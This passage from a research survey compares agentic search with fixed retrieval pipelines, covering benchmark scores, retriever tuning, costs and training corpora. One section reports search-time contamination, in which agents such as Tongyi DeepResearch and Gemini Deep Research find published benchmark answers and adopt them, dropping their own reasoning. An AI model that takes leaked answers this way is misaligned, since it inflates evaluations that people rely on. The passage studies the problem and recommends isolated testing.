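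The pipeline was better than the agent at improving the search results. With rewriting and reranking, it averaged 49.5 points on finance and grammar, while the agent averaged 43.9, slightly below the 45.5 of a plain single search. In the 10% of cases where the agent searched again, 53% of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. Answers improved at similar rates in both systems from the smallest Qwen3 model to one about fifty times its size, so the choice of language model made no difference to the comparison. The agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on finance and 3.6 times as many on grammar, and took about one and a half times as long.

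The agent searched only once in nine cases out of ten, so it made little use of its loop. Its instructions discouraged repetition ("Don't repeat actions unnecessarily"), and it had little reason to continue because the average question in the datasets has between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents. These results are a fair guide for a company whose users ask questions that one document can answer, but they are much less useful for questions like the one about the perfume, where the second query depends on the first result.

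### Nine searches instead of one

Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, tested an agent that can search repeatedly. (Their paper, *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, has the same main title as the work on command-line search, but it is a separate study with a different agent.) The NVIDIA agent starts with the results for the user's original question. It can then call a dense retriever any number of times and write down its reasoning before submitting a ranked list of documents. The baseline is a single search with the same embedding model, which turns text into vectors.

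Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used two benchmarks, ViDoRe v3 and BRIGHT. ViDoRe v3 covers company and government documents in six languages. BRIGHT contains questions whose relevant documents may share few words with them, such as a maths problem and the theorem that solves it. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, nDCG@10 rose from 64.4 to 69.2 on ViDoRe v3 and from 38.3 to 50.8 on BRIGHT, an average gain of 8.7 points. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the gains were 2.0 and 3.0 points. On ViDoRe v3, Opus made 9.2 searches per question and gpt-oss made 2.4. They suggest this may be one reason for the difference in gains.

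The average question took 107.4 seconds, against 0.67 for the single search, and used about 764,000 input tokens and 5,800 output tokens. These averages cover two models on ViDoRe v3 only, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 8.7-point gain, which is for Opus alone across both collections. On ViDoRe v3, Opus gained 4.9 points but took 136 seconds per question, about 200 times as long as the single search.

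A single search is also a weak baseline for the agent. A specialised pipeline called INF-X-Retriever led the BRIGHT leaderboard in March 2026 with 63.4 points, 12.5 more than the agent. But it scored 51.0 on ViDoRe v3, and even when Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave it their own embedding model, it reached 62.3, below the 64.4 of a plain search. A pipeline that suits one kind of question can therefore beat a general agent on that kind, but the agent did respectably on both collections without changes.

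### A fixed corpus for hard questions

A loop should help most on questions that need a chain of searches. The standard closed-corpus test for these is BrowseComp-Plus, which has 100,195 web documents. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions written so that the answers are hard to find online but easy to check. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, with three co-authors, including an assistant professor in West Bengal and another person with a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread", though the question doesn't mention bread.

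BrowseComp came without documents, so Chen and colleagues had to assemble a corpus that contained the evidence. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting each clue. They dropped the questions for which o3 gave no usable evidence or a cited page could not be downloaded, which left 1,005. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue, and looked for more pages where o3's were not enough. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed this review.

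Chen and colleagues added hard negatives, documents that look relevant but don't contain the evidence, because a corpus of only evidence would be too easy to search. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. In the finished corpus, the average question has 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 negatives.

BrowseComp-Plus guarantees that the answer is in the corpus, which isn't guaranteed in real corpora. It therefore measures how well a system finds existing evidence, but can't show whether a system recognises that its corpus has none.

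The first scores, from August 2025, are now out of date. Chen and colleagues reported 3.86% for Search-R1, the open model that Jin and colleagues had trained to search, with BM25 as its retriever. GPT-5 got 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All three systems had nominally similar autonomy because they could search repeatedly, but Search-R1 made 1.78 searches per question and GPT-5 made more than 21 with either retriever.

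### The whole question as a single query

These BrowseComp-Plus scores compare agents with one another, not with a pipeline. But Chen and colleagues also ran each retriever once with the full question as the query, as the simplest fixed pipeline does, and measured the share of the evidence it returned. They report the same measure for the agents, calculated over all the searches in a run.

| Retriever | One query, top 5 | One query, top 100 | One query, top 1,000 | GPT-5's own queries |
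|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 received five documents per search, or at most about 116 per question with BM25 and 109 with the dense retriever, so the fair comparison is with the fixed query's top 100 documents. With BM25, GPT-5's own queries retrieved about thirteen times as much of the evidence as the fixed query did. With the dense retriever, they retrieved about 1.7 times as much, and the fixed query came close only with its top 1,000 documents.

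The corpus and the retriever are the same in each row, so the difference comes from the queries. This difference is probably near the upper end of what an operator could expect, because BrowseComp uses questions chosen to resist a direct search. A pipeline with a good rewriter would also do better than searching with the raw question, although it would still have to write its query before learning that the publication is about bread.

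Most of the difficulty in answering correctly is finding the evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to search with BM25 instead, it answered 14.6% correctly.

### Scores in 2026

The highest published score on BrowseComp-Plus appears to be the 94.9% that *CORE* reported in November 2026 with GPT-5.4. CORE is a harness, the program that runs a model's tool calls and selects the text they return. For each query, it fetches 300 passages by dense retrieval, and a second model re-sorts them by comparing the query with each passage token by token. The agent receives only the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten passages and can request the surrounding text.

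| System | How it searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Chen and colleagues (2025) | BM25 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5, Chen and colleagues (2025) | Dense retrieval | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4, *CORE* (2026) | Dense retrieval, other harness (Tongyi DeepResearch) | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4, *CORE* (2026) | Dense retrieval, other harness (OpenResearcher) | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4, *CORE* (2026) | Dense retrieval, reranking and snippets | 94.9% |

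The three runs used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same index of passages, so the 10-point spread between them comes from the harness.

Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable, because each team picks its own language model to grade the answers. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), the official protocol uses Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and CORE used GPT-5.5. When another team regraded four of the 2025 runs with its own grader, the scores rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points. That difference is far too small to explain the rise since 2025, but a change of grader alone could account for a two-point lead.

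GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions with no search tool, so not all of a score comes from searching. The contribution of search is easier to see in a smaller model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, which in *CORE*'s tests answered 4.6% without tools, 62.6% with plain dense retrieval and 80.1% with the full harness.

Scores on this corpus are near 95%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Larger corpora are still hard. GPT-5.4 with CORE got 51.3% on 232 questions over about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% on 57 questions over 553 million web documents. The questions differ too, so corpus size doesn't fully explain these scores. Many documents in the largest corpus also repeat the same facts, which is an advantage.

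### How good does the retriever have to be?

In the 2025 results, a better retriever helped every agent. Replacing BM25 with dense retrieval raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's, from 15.5% to 36.1%. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) asked whether the lower BM25 scores came from word matching itself or only from how the earlier agents had used it.

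One of the two things Hsu and colleagues changed was the settings of BM25. They raised $k_1$, which controls how much repetition counts, from the usual 0.9 to 25. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, up from 1.7 times. They also set $b$ to 1, which applies the full discount for length. The usual settings suit short passages, and the documents in this corpus are long. On a sample of 100 questions, the new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. They were tuned on questions from the same benchmark, so an operator with another corpus would have to tune them again.

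The other change was retrieval depth. The Pi-Serini agent's search tool retrieves 1,000 documents but displays only five excerpts. The agent can then page down the list or open a document without having the whole list in its input.

With GPT-5 and BM25, the score rose from 58.3% in the regraded 2025 run to 74.6%, just above the 73.0% GPT-5 had reached with dense retrieval. With GPT-5.5, it was 83.1%. This shows that word matching can be enough for a strong agent, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from dense retrieval, because the 2025 dense runs had neither the deeper lists nor the reading tool. Hsu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5's searches surfaced 94.7% of the evidence, a figure that counts documents anywhere in the 1,000-item lists. The excerpts the agent saw covered 73.6%, according to Pi-Serini's logs.

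*Beyond Semantic Similarity*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the index with command-line tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with the dense retriever and 80.0% when it searched the raw files through Claude Code, a command-line agent. The cost of running the whole benchmark fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

The command-line agent did better mostly by making better use of documents, not by finding more of them. It answered 176 questions that the agent with the retriever missed, while the other agent answered 76 that it missed. In 142 of those 176 cases, the agent with the retriever had already found at least one document containing the answer, and in 59 it had found all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that precise access within documents matters more than finding additional ones. Part of the gain may come from reading more of each document, since the benchmark's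 standard search tool shows only the first 512 tokens. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, letting GPT-4.1 open full documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Li and colleagues also ran the test in which doubling the corpus lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell to 37.5%, even though the agent made 122 tool calls per question.

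A sophisticated retriever can even do worse than keyword matching. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a closed corpus of about 200,000 scientific papers and connected it to DR Tulu, an open research agent. On questions with one correct paper, and with ten results per search, the agent found that paper 81.2% of the time using BM25, but only 63.0% and 49.3% of the time using two dense retrievers based on large language models. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to DR Tulu's queries, which are strings of keywords. These suit BM25's word matching, while the dense retrievers were trained on natural language. Dense retrievers also lose detail when they compress a long paper into a single vector. On open-ended questions with many relevant papers, the better dense retriever slightly outperformed BM25, with 33.0% against 30.7%.

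Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, tested retrievers both alone and inside an agent. BM25 performed poorly when given a long question in a single search, but became competitive once an agent could write follow-up queries. The follow-ups contain words the agent picked up from earlier results, so differences in wording between question and document matter less. But the strongest dense retriever they tested outperformed BM25 in both settings.

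These experiments suggest that a good query writer can make up for a retriever that handles synonyms poorly. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues similarly found that the gap between a weak and a strong embedding model shrank by 57% on average when an agent did the searching. But good queries don't help if the retriever ranks the right document too low for the agent to see, which is why tuning BM25 raised an already strong agent's score by 18 points.

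Much then depends on how well the model searches. With the same tools and corpus, Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%. In the runs, they noticed that both models guessed at answers and searched for them. When a guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, whereas Opus often kept searching around the same wrong candidate. More searching didn't help by itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most tool calls of the models tested, 41 per question, and had the lowest score, 54.8%.

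### What the extra searches cost

An agent's bill grows faster than its number of searches. In most systems every result stays in the model's input for the rest of the run, and the model reads the whole input again at each step. If each search returns $s$ tokens, then after $n$ searches the model has processed

$$s\,(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of search results. With five excerpts of 512 tokens per search and 23 searches, as in GPT-5's runs with BM25, that makes about 707,000 tokens, although the excerpts themselves add up to only 59,000. Doubling the number of searches roughly quadruples the total.

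Caching and cheaper models can reduce the cost without giving up the loop. Model providers can store input they have already processed and charge less for reusing it. In tests of Pi-Serini on 100 questions, between 82% and 90% of all tokens came from such a cache. Its full run with GPT-5 cost $95 for the 830 questions, about 11 cents each, whereas the 2025 run with the same model and BM25 had cost $400. With the cheaper model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Pi-Serini cost 3.5 cents per question and scored 68.1%, still higher than any BM25 agent in 2025.

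Returning less text also helps. *CORE* sends GPT-5.4 about 3,400 tokens per search, while the Tongyi DeepResearch harness sends about 26,000. If a snippet appears again, CORE replaces it with a short reference to the first appearance.

A third way is to stop sooner. Pi-Serini gives the agent 300 seconds per question. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the search tools and instructs the model to answer with what it has. When Hsu and colleagues raised the limit to an hour on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 82% to 83% and the cost from $21.70 to $26.30. Better guidance can also shorten a run. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports 84% accuracy on 100 of the benchmark's questions with the small model Qwen3.8-27B, using about half as many turns as the most accurate system it was compared with.

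How much an extra search is worth depends on the user. Zhao and colleagues penalize extra searches in one of their scores, which multiplies the quality of an answer, from 1 to 5, by $e^{-0.05(R-1)}$, where $R$ is the number of search rounds. A perfect answer therefore scores higher than a 4 from a single round only if it takes five rounds or fewer. They chose the rate of 0.05, but someone preparing a legal case would set it much lower, and someone running a customer helpline would set it much higher.

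### When a fixed pipeline is enough

A pipeline is enough when a single search finds what the answer needs. Operators can check this on their own corpus by running past questions with known right documents through the retriever once and measuring how often those documents appear among the top results. On BrowseComp-Plus the rate for BM25 was 1.2%, which rules out a simple pipeline. If a hospital found that the right guideline came up in the top five for 95% of its staff's questions, an agent could do little to improve the search.

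A pipeline also has the advantage when questions fall within a narrow, familiar range, because someone can tune it for them. The results on finance, grammar and the BRIGHT leaderboard all fit this pattern. A pipeline is also the better choice when speed matters. *BoundaryMORPH* (2026), which studies how to rerank many candidates on a limited budget, compared its fixed methods with an agentic loop on NeuCLIR, a cross-language search test. The loop gave worse results for the same waiting time, even though it ran on eight GPUs and the fixed methods ran on one. The loop used a small 9-billion-parameter model that could carry forward only its own short notes, so a stronger agent might have done better, but it would probably not have been faster.

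Many operators will have both kinds of question. Most of a hospital's queries may concern a single dose, while a few require combining a guideline, a drug interaction and an exception for kidney disease. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend mixing the two approaches, and CORE already does so, because each search by its agent triggers a fixed sequence of retrieval and reranking. An operator could also run one search for every question and start the loop only when the results fall short. The agent of Esfandiarpoor and colleagues already starts with the results of such a search, which take less than a second. Something would still have to decide when those results fall short, and the agent that skipped half of its FEVER searches is a reason to test the model before giving it that decision.

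## What does opening the corpus change when the model still writes the queries?

A search agent can be trained on one corpus and used on another, as Qu and colleagues' agent was. An operator therefore has to decide separately how open the corpus should be in training and in use, and evidence about one decision doesn't settle the other. For example, a hospital could buy an agent that learned by searching the live web and restrict it to the hospital's own library.

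### Training on the live web

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training reinforces what the model did in its better attempts. This takes a huge number of searches. Qu and colleagues estimate that the 73.2 million tool calls in their training run would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on the live web.

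Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained an agent on the live web. They argued that training on a fixed corpus relies on the false assumption that the corpus contains everything the agent will need. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, it attempted 256 questions 16 times each, with up to ten tool calls per attempt. They needed a cluster of 50 servers to handle the traffic, and some websites blocked the crawler or returned irrelevant text.

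The DeepResearcher agent had the highest accuracy on all seven question sets in tests by Zheng and colleagues, with a language model grading the answers. The most relevant comparison is with R1-Searcher, which was trained on stored pages but searched the web in the test. DeepResearcher led it by 7.2 points on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step questions, and by 0.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-step set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training in real web environments is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents.

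But the two agents differed in more than their training corpus. DeepResearcher chose which pages to open, and a helper model read them section by section. R1-Searcher received summaries of the first three results, and Zheng and colleagues describe its searches as restricted to English Wikipedia. If that restriction also applied on Bamboogle, it put R1-Searcher at a disadvantage, because some of Bamboogle's answers come from outside English Wikipedia.

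In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared more agents of the same size on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. The best agent trained on a static or simulated web averaged 50.9%. Other teams' agents trained on the live web averaged between 56.6% and 66.8%. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that live interaction matters in training.

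But these agents came from different teams, which used different training questions, scoring rules and training lengths. Wan and colleagues raised their agent's average from 61.4% to 71.1% by changing such training choices while keeping the same corpus. They had a language model score the training answers instead of counting shared words, switched the learning algorithm, filtered out poor questions and let the agent recover from malformed tool calls. That gain of 9.7 points is larger than the 5.8-point gap between the best agent trained without the live web and the weakest one trained on it.

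The size of the live-web advantage also varies between tests. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Zheng and colleagues found that DeepResearcher led Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained on stored Wikipedia pages, by about 18 points. Wan and colleagues, who first removed faulty questions, found a lead of 7 points.

### Training on stored pages

*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison by training the same model both ways. The model has 7 billion parameters and answers questions about pictures. One copy learned with text searches over a 2025 dump of Wikipedia and the other with live Google searches, with all other settings identical. After one pass through the training questions, the Google-trained copy averaged about 50.7% accuracy across five benchmarks, 1.88 points higher than the Wikipedia-trained copy, but its tool calls took 13 times as long.

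The comparison tests only text search, because both copies used the same stored results for image searches. Yan and colleagues also report only one run of each, and a gap of under two points could easily change with another run. They attribute the success of local training partly to their scoring rule, which gives the model some reward for correctly deciding whether to search, even if Wikipedia doesn't contain the answer. But average accuracy barely changed when they removed that reward, so it probably isn't the main reason.

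In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) invented their training corpus. They generated about 3,600 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities, had a language model write a Wikipedia-style page for each, and built more than 41,000 questions from chains of up to twelve links between them. They ran 15 queries for each link and kept it only if at least five found the target page. A search could therefore reach the answer to every question, and the model could not already know it from its parameters.

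An agent trained in this small invented world did well on the real web. Given four attempts at each question, it solved 44 of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. A web-trained version of another agent, ASearcher, solved 40. On xbench-DeepSearch, another hard search test, the first agent scored 49% and ASearcher scored 32%. Training ASearcher on the web cost more than $500 in search fees per run.

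Here too, the corpus was only one of several differences. The SearchGym agent has a separate tool for opening pages, which it used about once per question, while ASearcher rarely opened one. When Zhang and colleagues removed this tool and returned full pages with every search, their agent solved 37 GAIA questions, fewer than the web-trained ASearcher.

Their tables also include a version of ASearcher trained with local search, which was better than the web-trained version on some benchmarks and worse on others. On GAIA, the local version solved 27 questions, 13 fewer than the web-trained version. It led by 11 points on xbench-DeepSearch and by an average of 2 points on seven standard question sets over stored Wikipedia pages.

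Qu and colleagues report another result in favour of local training. Their agent, trained on stored web pages, beat AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, on all eight benchmarks, scoring 71.3% against 63.9% on GAIA. During training, its accuracy on GAIA rose together with its accuracy on the stored pages, which suggests that it was learning skills that carried over to GAIA. But the choice of training questions alone can produce a gap of that size. In a separate test, adding questions they had generated to a standard set raised the GAIA score from 58.7% to 66.8%.

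An agent can learn without running searches during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports competitive results for a small agent that learned from stored examples by preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones.

All the models in these comparisons are small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models, which start training with more knowledge and may need less practice at searching.

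### Questions that the corpus could not answer

Zheng and colleagues were right that evidence can be missing from a fixed corpus, and a great deal was missing from the one most researchers used. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined that corpus, the 2018 Wikipedia passages prepared by Karpukhin and colleagues. They checked it against three popular sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which list the documents that support each answer. The corpus lacked 295,331 of those documents. Of the 9,000 questions sampled for training, 3,321, or 37%, depended on evidence that no query could retrieve.

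Such questions might seem harmless, because a model that always fails learns nothing from them. In the training method they used, the model attempts each question eight times, and an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect.

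The problem arises when some attempts succeed. Suppose the model guesses the answer from parametric knowledge in two of eight attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the two correct attempts get a weight of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then reinforces the searches that came before the correct guesses, although none of them found the evidence, and discourages searches in the other attempts that may have been just as sensible.

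With the training method from *Search-R1*, at least one of the eight attempts was correct on 1,697 of the questions that lacked evidence. All eight were correct on 831 of those, and the other 866 had mixed results. Training could therefore reward guessing on almost a tenth of its questions. With the three other training methods that Zhao, Ding and colleagues tested, there were between 698 and 890 such questions.

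They then repaired the corpus by adding the missing documents and trained an 8-billion-parameter model again with each of the four methods. *Search-R1* rewards only the final answer, while the other three also assign credit to individual steps. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on five question sets.

| Training method | Original corpus for training and testing | Repaired for testing only | Repaired for training only | Repaired for both |
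|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 44.6 |

Repairing the corpus for both training and testing added 8.9 to 13.3 points. The choice of training method mattered less, since the best and worst methods were only 4.9 points apart on the repaired corpus and 1.1 points apart on the original. The original corpus also hid real differences between the methods, with *Search-R1* ranking third there but first on the repaired corpus.

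Most of the improvement came from using the repaired corpus at test time, which added about 7 points for agents trained on the original corpus. Training on the repaired corpus as well added another 2 to 6 points. This added training benefit is therefore real in most cases, but it doesn't always exceed the differences between methods, contrary to what Zhao, Ding and colleagues suggest.

Two checks support their explanation. When they removed the unanswerable questions from the training set, agents trained on the two corpora scored within about one point of each other. The added documents also improved test accuracy where expected. For the agent trained with the *Search-R1* method on the repaired corpus, including these documents at test time raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 46.0% to 70.6%. On Bamboogle, whose documents they had not set out to add, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 47.0%.

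An operator can't expect an improvement of this size from ordinary upkeep of its library, because Zhao, Ding and colleagues had lists of exactly which documents the questions needed. A hospital has no such list for next month's questions, but it can look up which of last month's questions had no good source in the library.

Search fees also kept them from running the same experiments on the live web, so nobody knows how much of a live-web advantage would remain against a repaired corpus. Still, their results suggest why the training studies disagree. Jin and colleagues trained *Search-R1* on 2018 Wikipedia passages, and it was the strongest agent trained without the live web in Wan and colleagues' comparison. Replacing such a corpus with the web both opens the corpus and supplies the missing articles. The repair supplied those articles while keeping the corpus closed, and the 2 to 6 points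 it added through training are about as large as the 5.8-point gap that Wan and colleagues found.

The successful local methods mostly dealt with missing evidence in advance. Zhang and colleagues built a corpus in which every question had an answer, and Qu and colleagues collected web pages for each question. *RAG-R1* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained on Wikipedia from 2019 and dropped questions that a much larger model could not answer in ten attempts. Without this filter, an agent that sends one query at a time fell from 39.2% to 36.5% average accuracy on four multi-step question sets. A version that sends several queries at once scored highest of the systems compared when connected to live Google search, which it had never used in training.

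The effects of missing documents can be mistaken for a disadvantage of closed corpora in general. If an agent does badly after training on a closed corpus, a researcher should first check whether the corpus contained the evidence the agent needed.

### Using one agent on stored pages and on the live web

The simplest experiment on a finished agent is to change what it searches. Zheng and colleagues did this with Search-o1, running it once over stored Wikipedia passages and once on the web. Search-o1 follows written instructions and has no special training in search. The table shows the share of answers that the grading model judged correct.

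| Question set | Stored Wikipedia | Live web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57.4% | 55.1% | −2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 69.5% | +8.4 |
| HotpotQA | 40.8% | 42.4% | +1.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.8% | 37.7% | +4.9 |
| MuSiQue | 21.3% | 19.7% | −1.6 |
| PopQA | 42.4% | 43.4% | +1.0 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4% | 53.6% | +15.2 |

Excluding Bamboogle, using the web raised scores by an average of 2 points, though it lowered them on two sets. Some of the gain may come from reading more text, because the agent could open whole pages on the web but saw only snippets of the stored passages.

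Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage can explain only part of the differences on Bamboogle, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to questions that need outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' agent answered 64.8% of Bamboogle correctly while searching a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot, more than Search-o1 did while searching the whole web. The grading models differ, but the result suggests that a better searcher can find in Wikipedia much of what seems to be missing from it.

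A simple formula shows when a more open corpus helps. Let $c$ be the share of questions whose evidence is in the corpus, $a$ the agent's accuracy on those questions, and $m$ its accuracy on the rest, where it has to rely on parametric knowledge. Its overall accuracy is

$$A=c\,a+(1-c)\,m$$

Opening the corpus raises $c$, but it can lower $a$, because the right document now competes with many more wrong ones. Suppose a hospital's library covers 95% of its staff's questions, and the agent gets 90% of those right and 30% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 87%. If the web covered every question, it would be better only if the agent answered more than 87% of them correctly there. If the library covered only 60% of the questions, overall accuracy would be 66%, and the web would only have to beat that. These figures are invented, but a hospital can estimate its own from a sample of past questions.

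Yan and colleagues measured the value of wider coverage while holding the queries fixed. They took 246 questions on which their agent had searched Google and reran those queries over their Wikipedia dump. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the dump, a difference of about 20 questions. They see this as proof that the agent's search skills don't depend on one search engine. The difference also measures what the closed corpus lacked, but probably overestimates it. Whenever the agent searched more than once, it had written its later queries after reading Google's results, and it couldn't adapt them to results from the dump. The retrievers also differed, so some of the 20 questions may reflect Google's better ranking.

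Encyclopedias are narrow closed corpora, and a stored copy of a large part of the web might lose much less. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service over two such copies. One contains about 87 million English pages collected in 2022, chosen from the most visited part of the web and filtered for spam. The other contains more than 180 million documents from a December 2024 crawl. The service returns results in under half a second and can supply the stored text of a page, so a reader can check a citation even if the original has changed or disappeared.

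Ning and colleagues connected several deep-research systems to this service and found that their reports were about as good as those written with commercial web search. But the test questions favour the stored copies. They come from a collection of about 96,000 complex Bing queries, chosen because users had clicked on several documents, and those documents are in the same 2022 web collection as the first copy. Their own retriever placed about 78% of the clicked documents among its top 100 results. The test therefore shows that a frozen copy can replace the web for broad questions of lasting interest. It doesn't measure how well the copy works for questions about the past week or about something that only a rarely visited page mentions.

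### What a frozen corpus misses

An outdated corpus is harder to compensate for than missing pages, because no query can find a document written after the snapshot. In Lewis and colleagues' test on world leaders, most answers were wrong when the index came from the wrong year. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent research, warns that agents trained only on local databases may also struggle with outdated information and perform worse in open environments.

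The comparisons of live and stored search provide little evidence about this drawback, because their questions mostly have stable answers. Zheng and colleagues removed time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, from their training set. Their agent, though trained on the live web, therefore got no practice with the kind of question for which the live web is most useful. The search results used in training weren't always live either, because the system saved money by storing each query's results for a period such as seven days and reusing them if the model repeated the query.

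An operator can make a closed corpus fresher by updating it more often. If a hospital takes a new snapshot every 30 days, the agent can't find a new guideline until 15 days after its release on average, and 30 at most. Nightly snapshots cut the delay to less than a day. A hospital tracking only a few hundred guidelines can do this cheaply. For a company that needs news from thousands of unpredictable sources, keeping a corpus this fresh would mean running its own web crawler, so live search makes more sense.

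An open corpus gives the model broader coverage and fresher information, but it exposes the model to unwanted content, including pages written to mislead or hijack it. The open web also makes it harder to measure how well an agent works.

### Test answers on the open web

Most deep-research systems reach the web through commercial search services, whose indexes and rankings change over time. If an agent scores 60% in March and 65% in June, its developers can't tell whether the agent or the search service has improved. Ning and colleagues built their service partly because rankings over a frozen copy stay stable from one run to the next.

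A more serious problem is that the web contains the answers to public benchmarks. Researchers publish benchmarks on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and other sites copy them. An agent that searches for help with a benchmark question can find that question and its official answer. Han and colleagues named this search-time contamination in 2025, and looked for it by checking whether an agent had retrieved any pages from Hugging Face.

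That check misses copies on other sites, and a visit to Hugging Face doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or an exam site, which they found using address patterns. In the next, the agent retrieves the wording or source text of the question without the answer, which they found by matching text. In the worst, the agent retrieves the question and the answer together, and they used a language model to judge whether a page gave the answer away.

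On MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams that many websites reproduce, the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the official answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On five other sets of medical questions, the figure was between 1% and 8%. These are probably undercounts, because on one set where people had also labelled the cases by hand, the detector used to identify retrieved answers found 83% of them, with no false positives.

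When the agent found a published answer, it usually adopted it, and its accuracy in those cases was above 95% on most sets. In one case it was working through a question step by step, found the answer on the homework site Chegg, and dropped its own reasoning. Commercial products have the same problem. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another exam-based set.

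It is less certain how much this raises scores. Wang and colleagues estimate up to 4 percentage points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. That figure appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on those where its searches had turned up no suspicious addresses (20.8%). But the agent retrieved an actual answer for only three questions, which could add at most 2 points.

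The method also assumes that questions with and without leakage are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses than on the rest, perhaps because it searched longer on harder questions. Comparing the two groups can therefore hide or exaggerate inflation. A better experiment would run the agent twice on the same questions, once with the leaking pages blocked.

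Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in isolated environments, publishing their search logs and keeping some test questions private. A closed corpus makes isolation easier, because a program can scan every document for the test questions before the first run and delete any matches. Even a frozen copy of the web needs this scan. A crawl from December 2024, for example, could well include exam sites that reproduce questions from MedQA, which appeared in 2021. A hospital choosing between two agents can avoid most of this contamination by testing both on its own staff's past questions, provided nobody has put those online with the answers.

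## Can a search written by a model be reconstructed and checked afterwards?

Publishing search logs, as Wang and colleagues recommend, only helps if other people can use them to check a run. They might want to predict which documents a question will reach before anyone asks it. They might also want to replay a recorded run, sending its queries to the search tool again and comparing the results with the record, or to rerun the system from the start with the original question.

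A fixed pipeline with a deterministic retriever and a pinned snapshot allows all three, since its query depends only on the question. (A pipeline with a language model as its rewriter is less predictable, because the rewriter may word the query differently next time.)

An agent's model draws each query from a probability distribution. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, with a $\sim$ to mark the draw, each step is

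$$(\tau_t,p_t)\sim\mathcal{M}(q,H_{t-1}),\qquad o_t=\tau_t(p_t)$$

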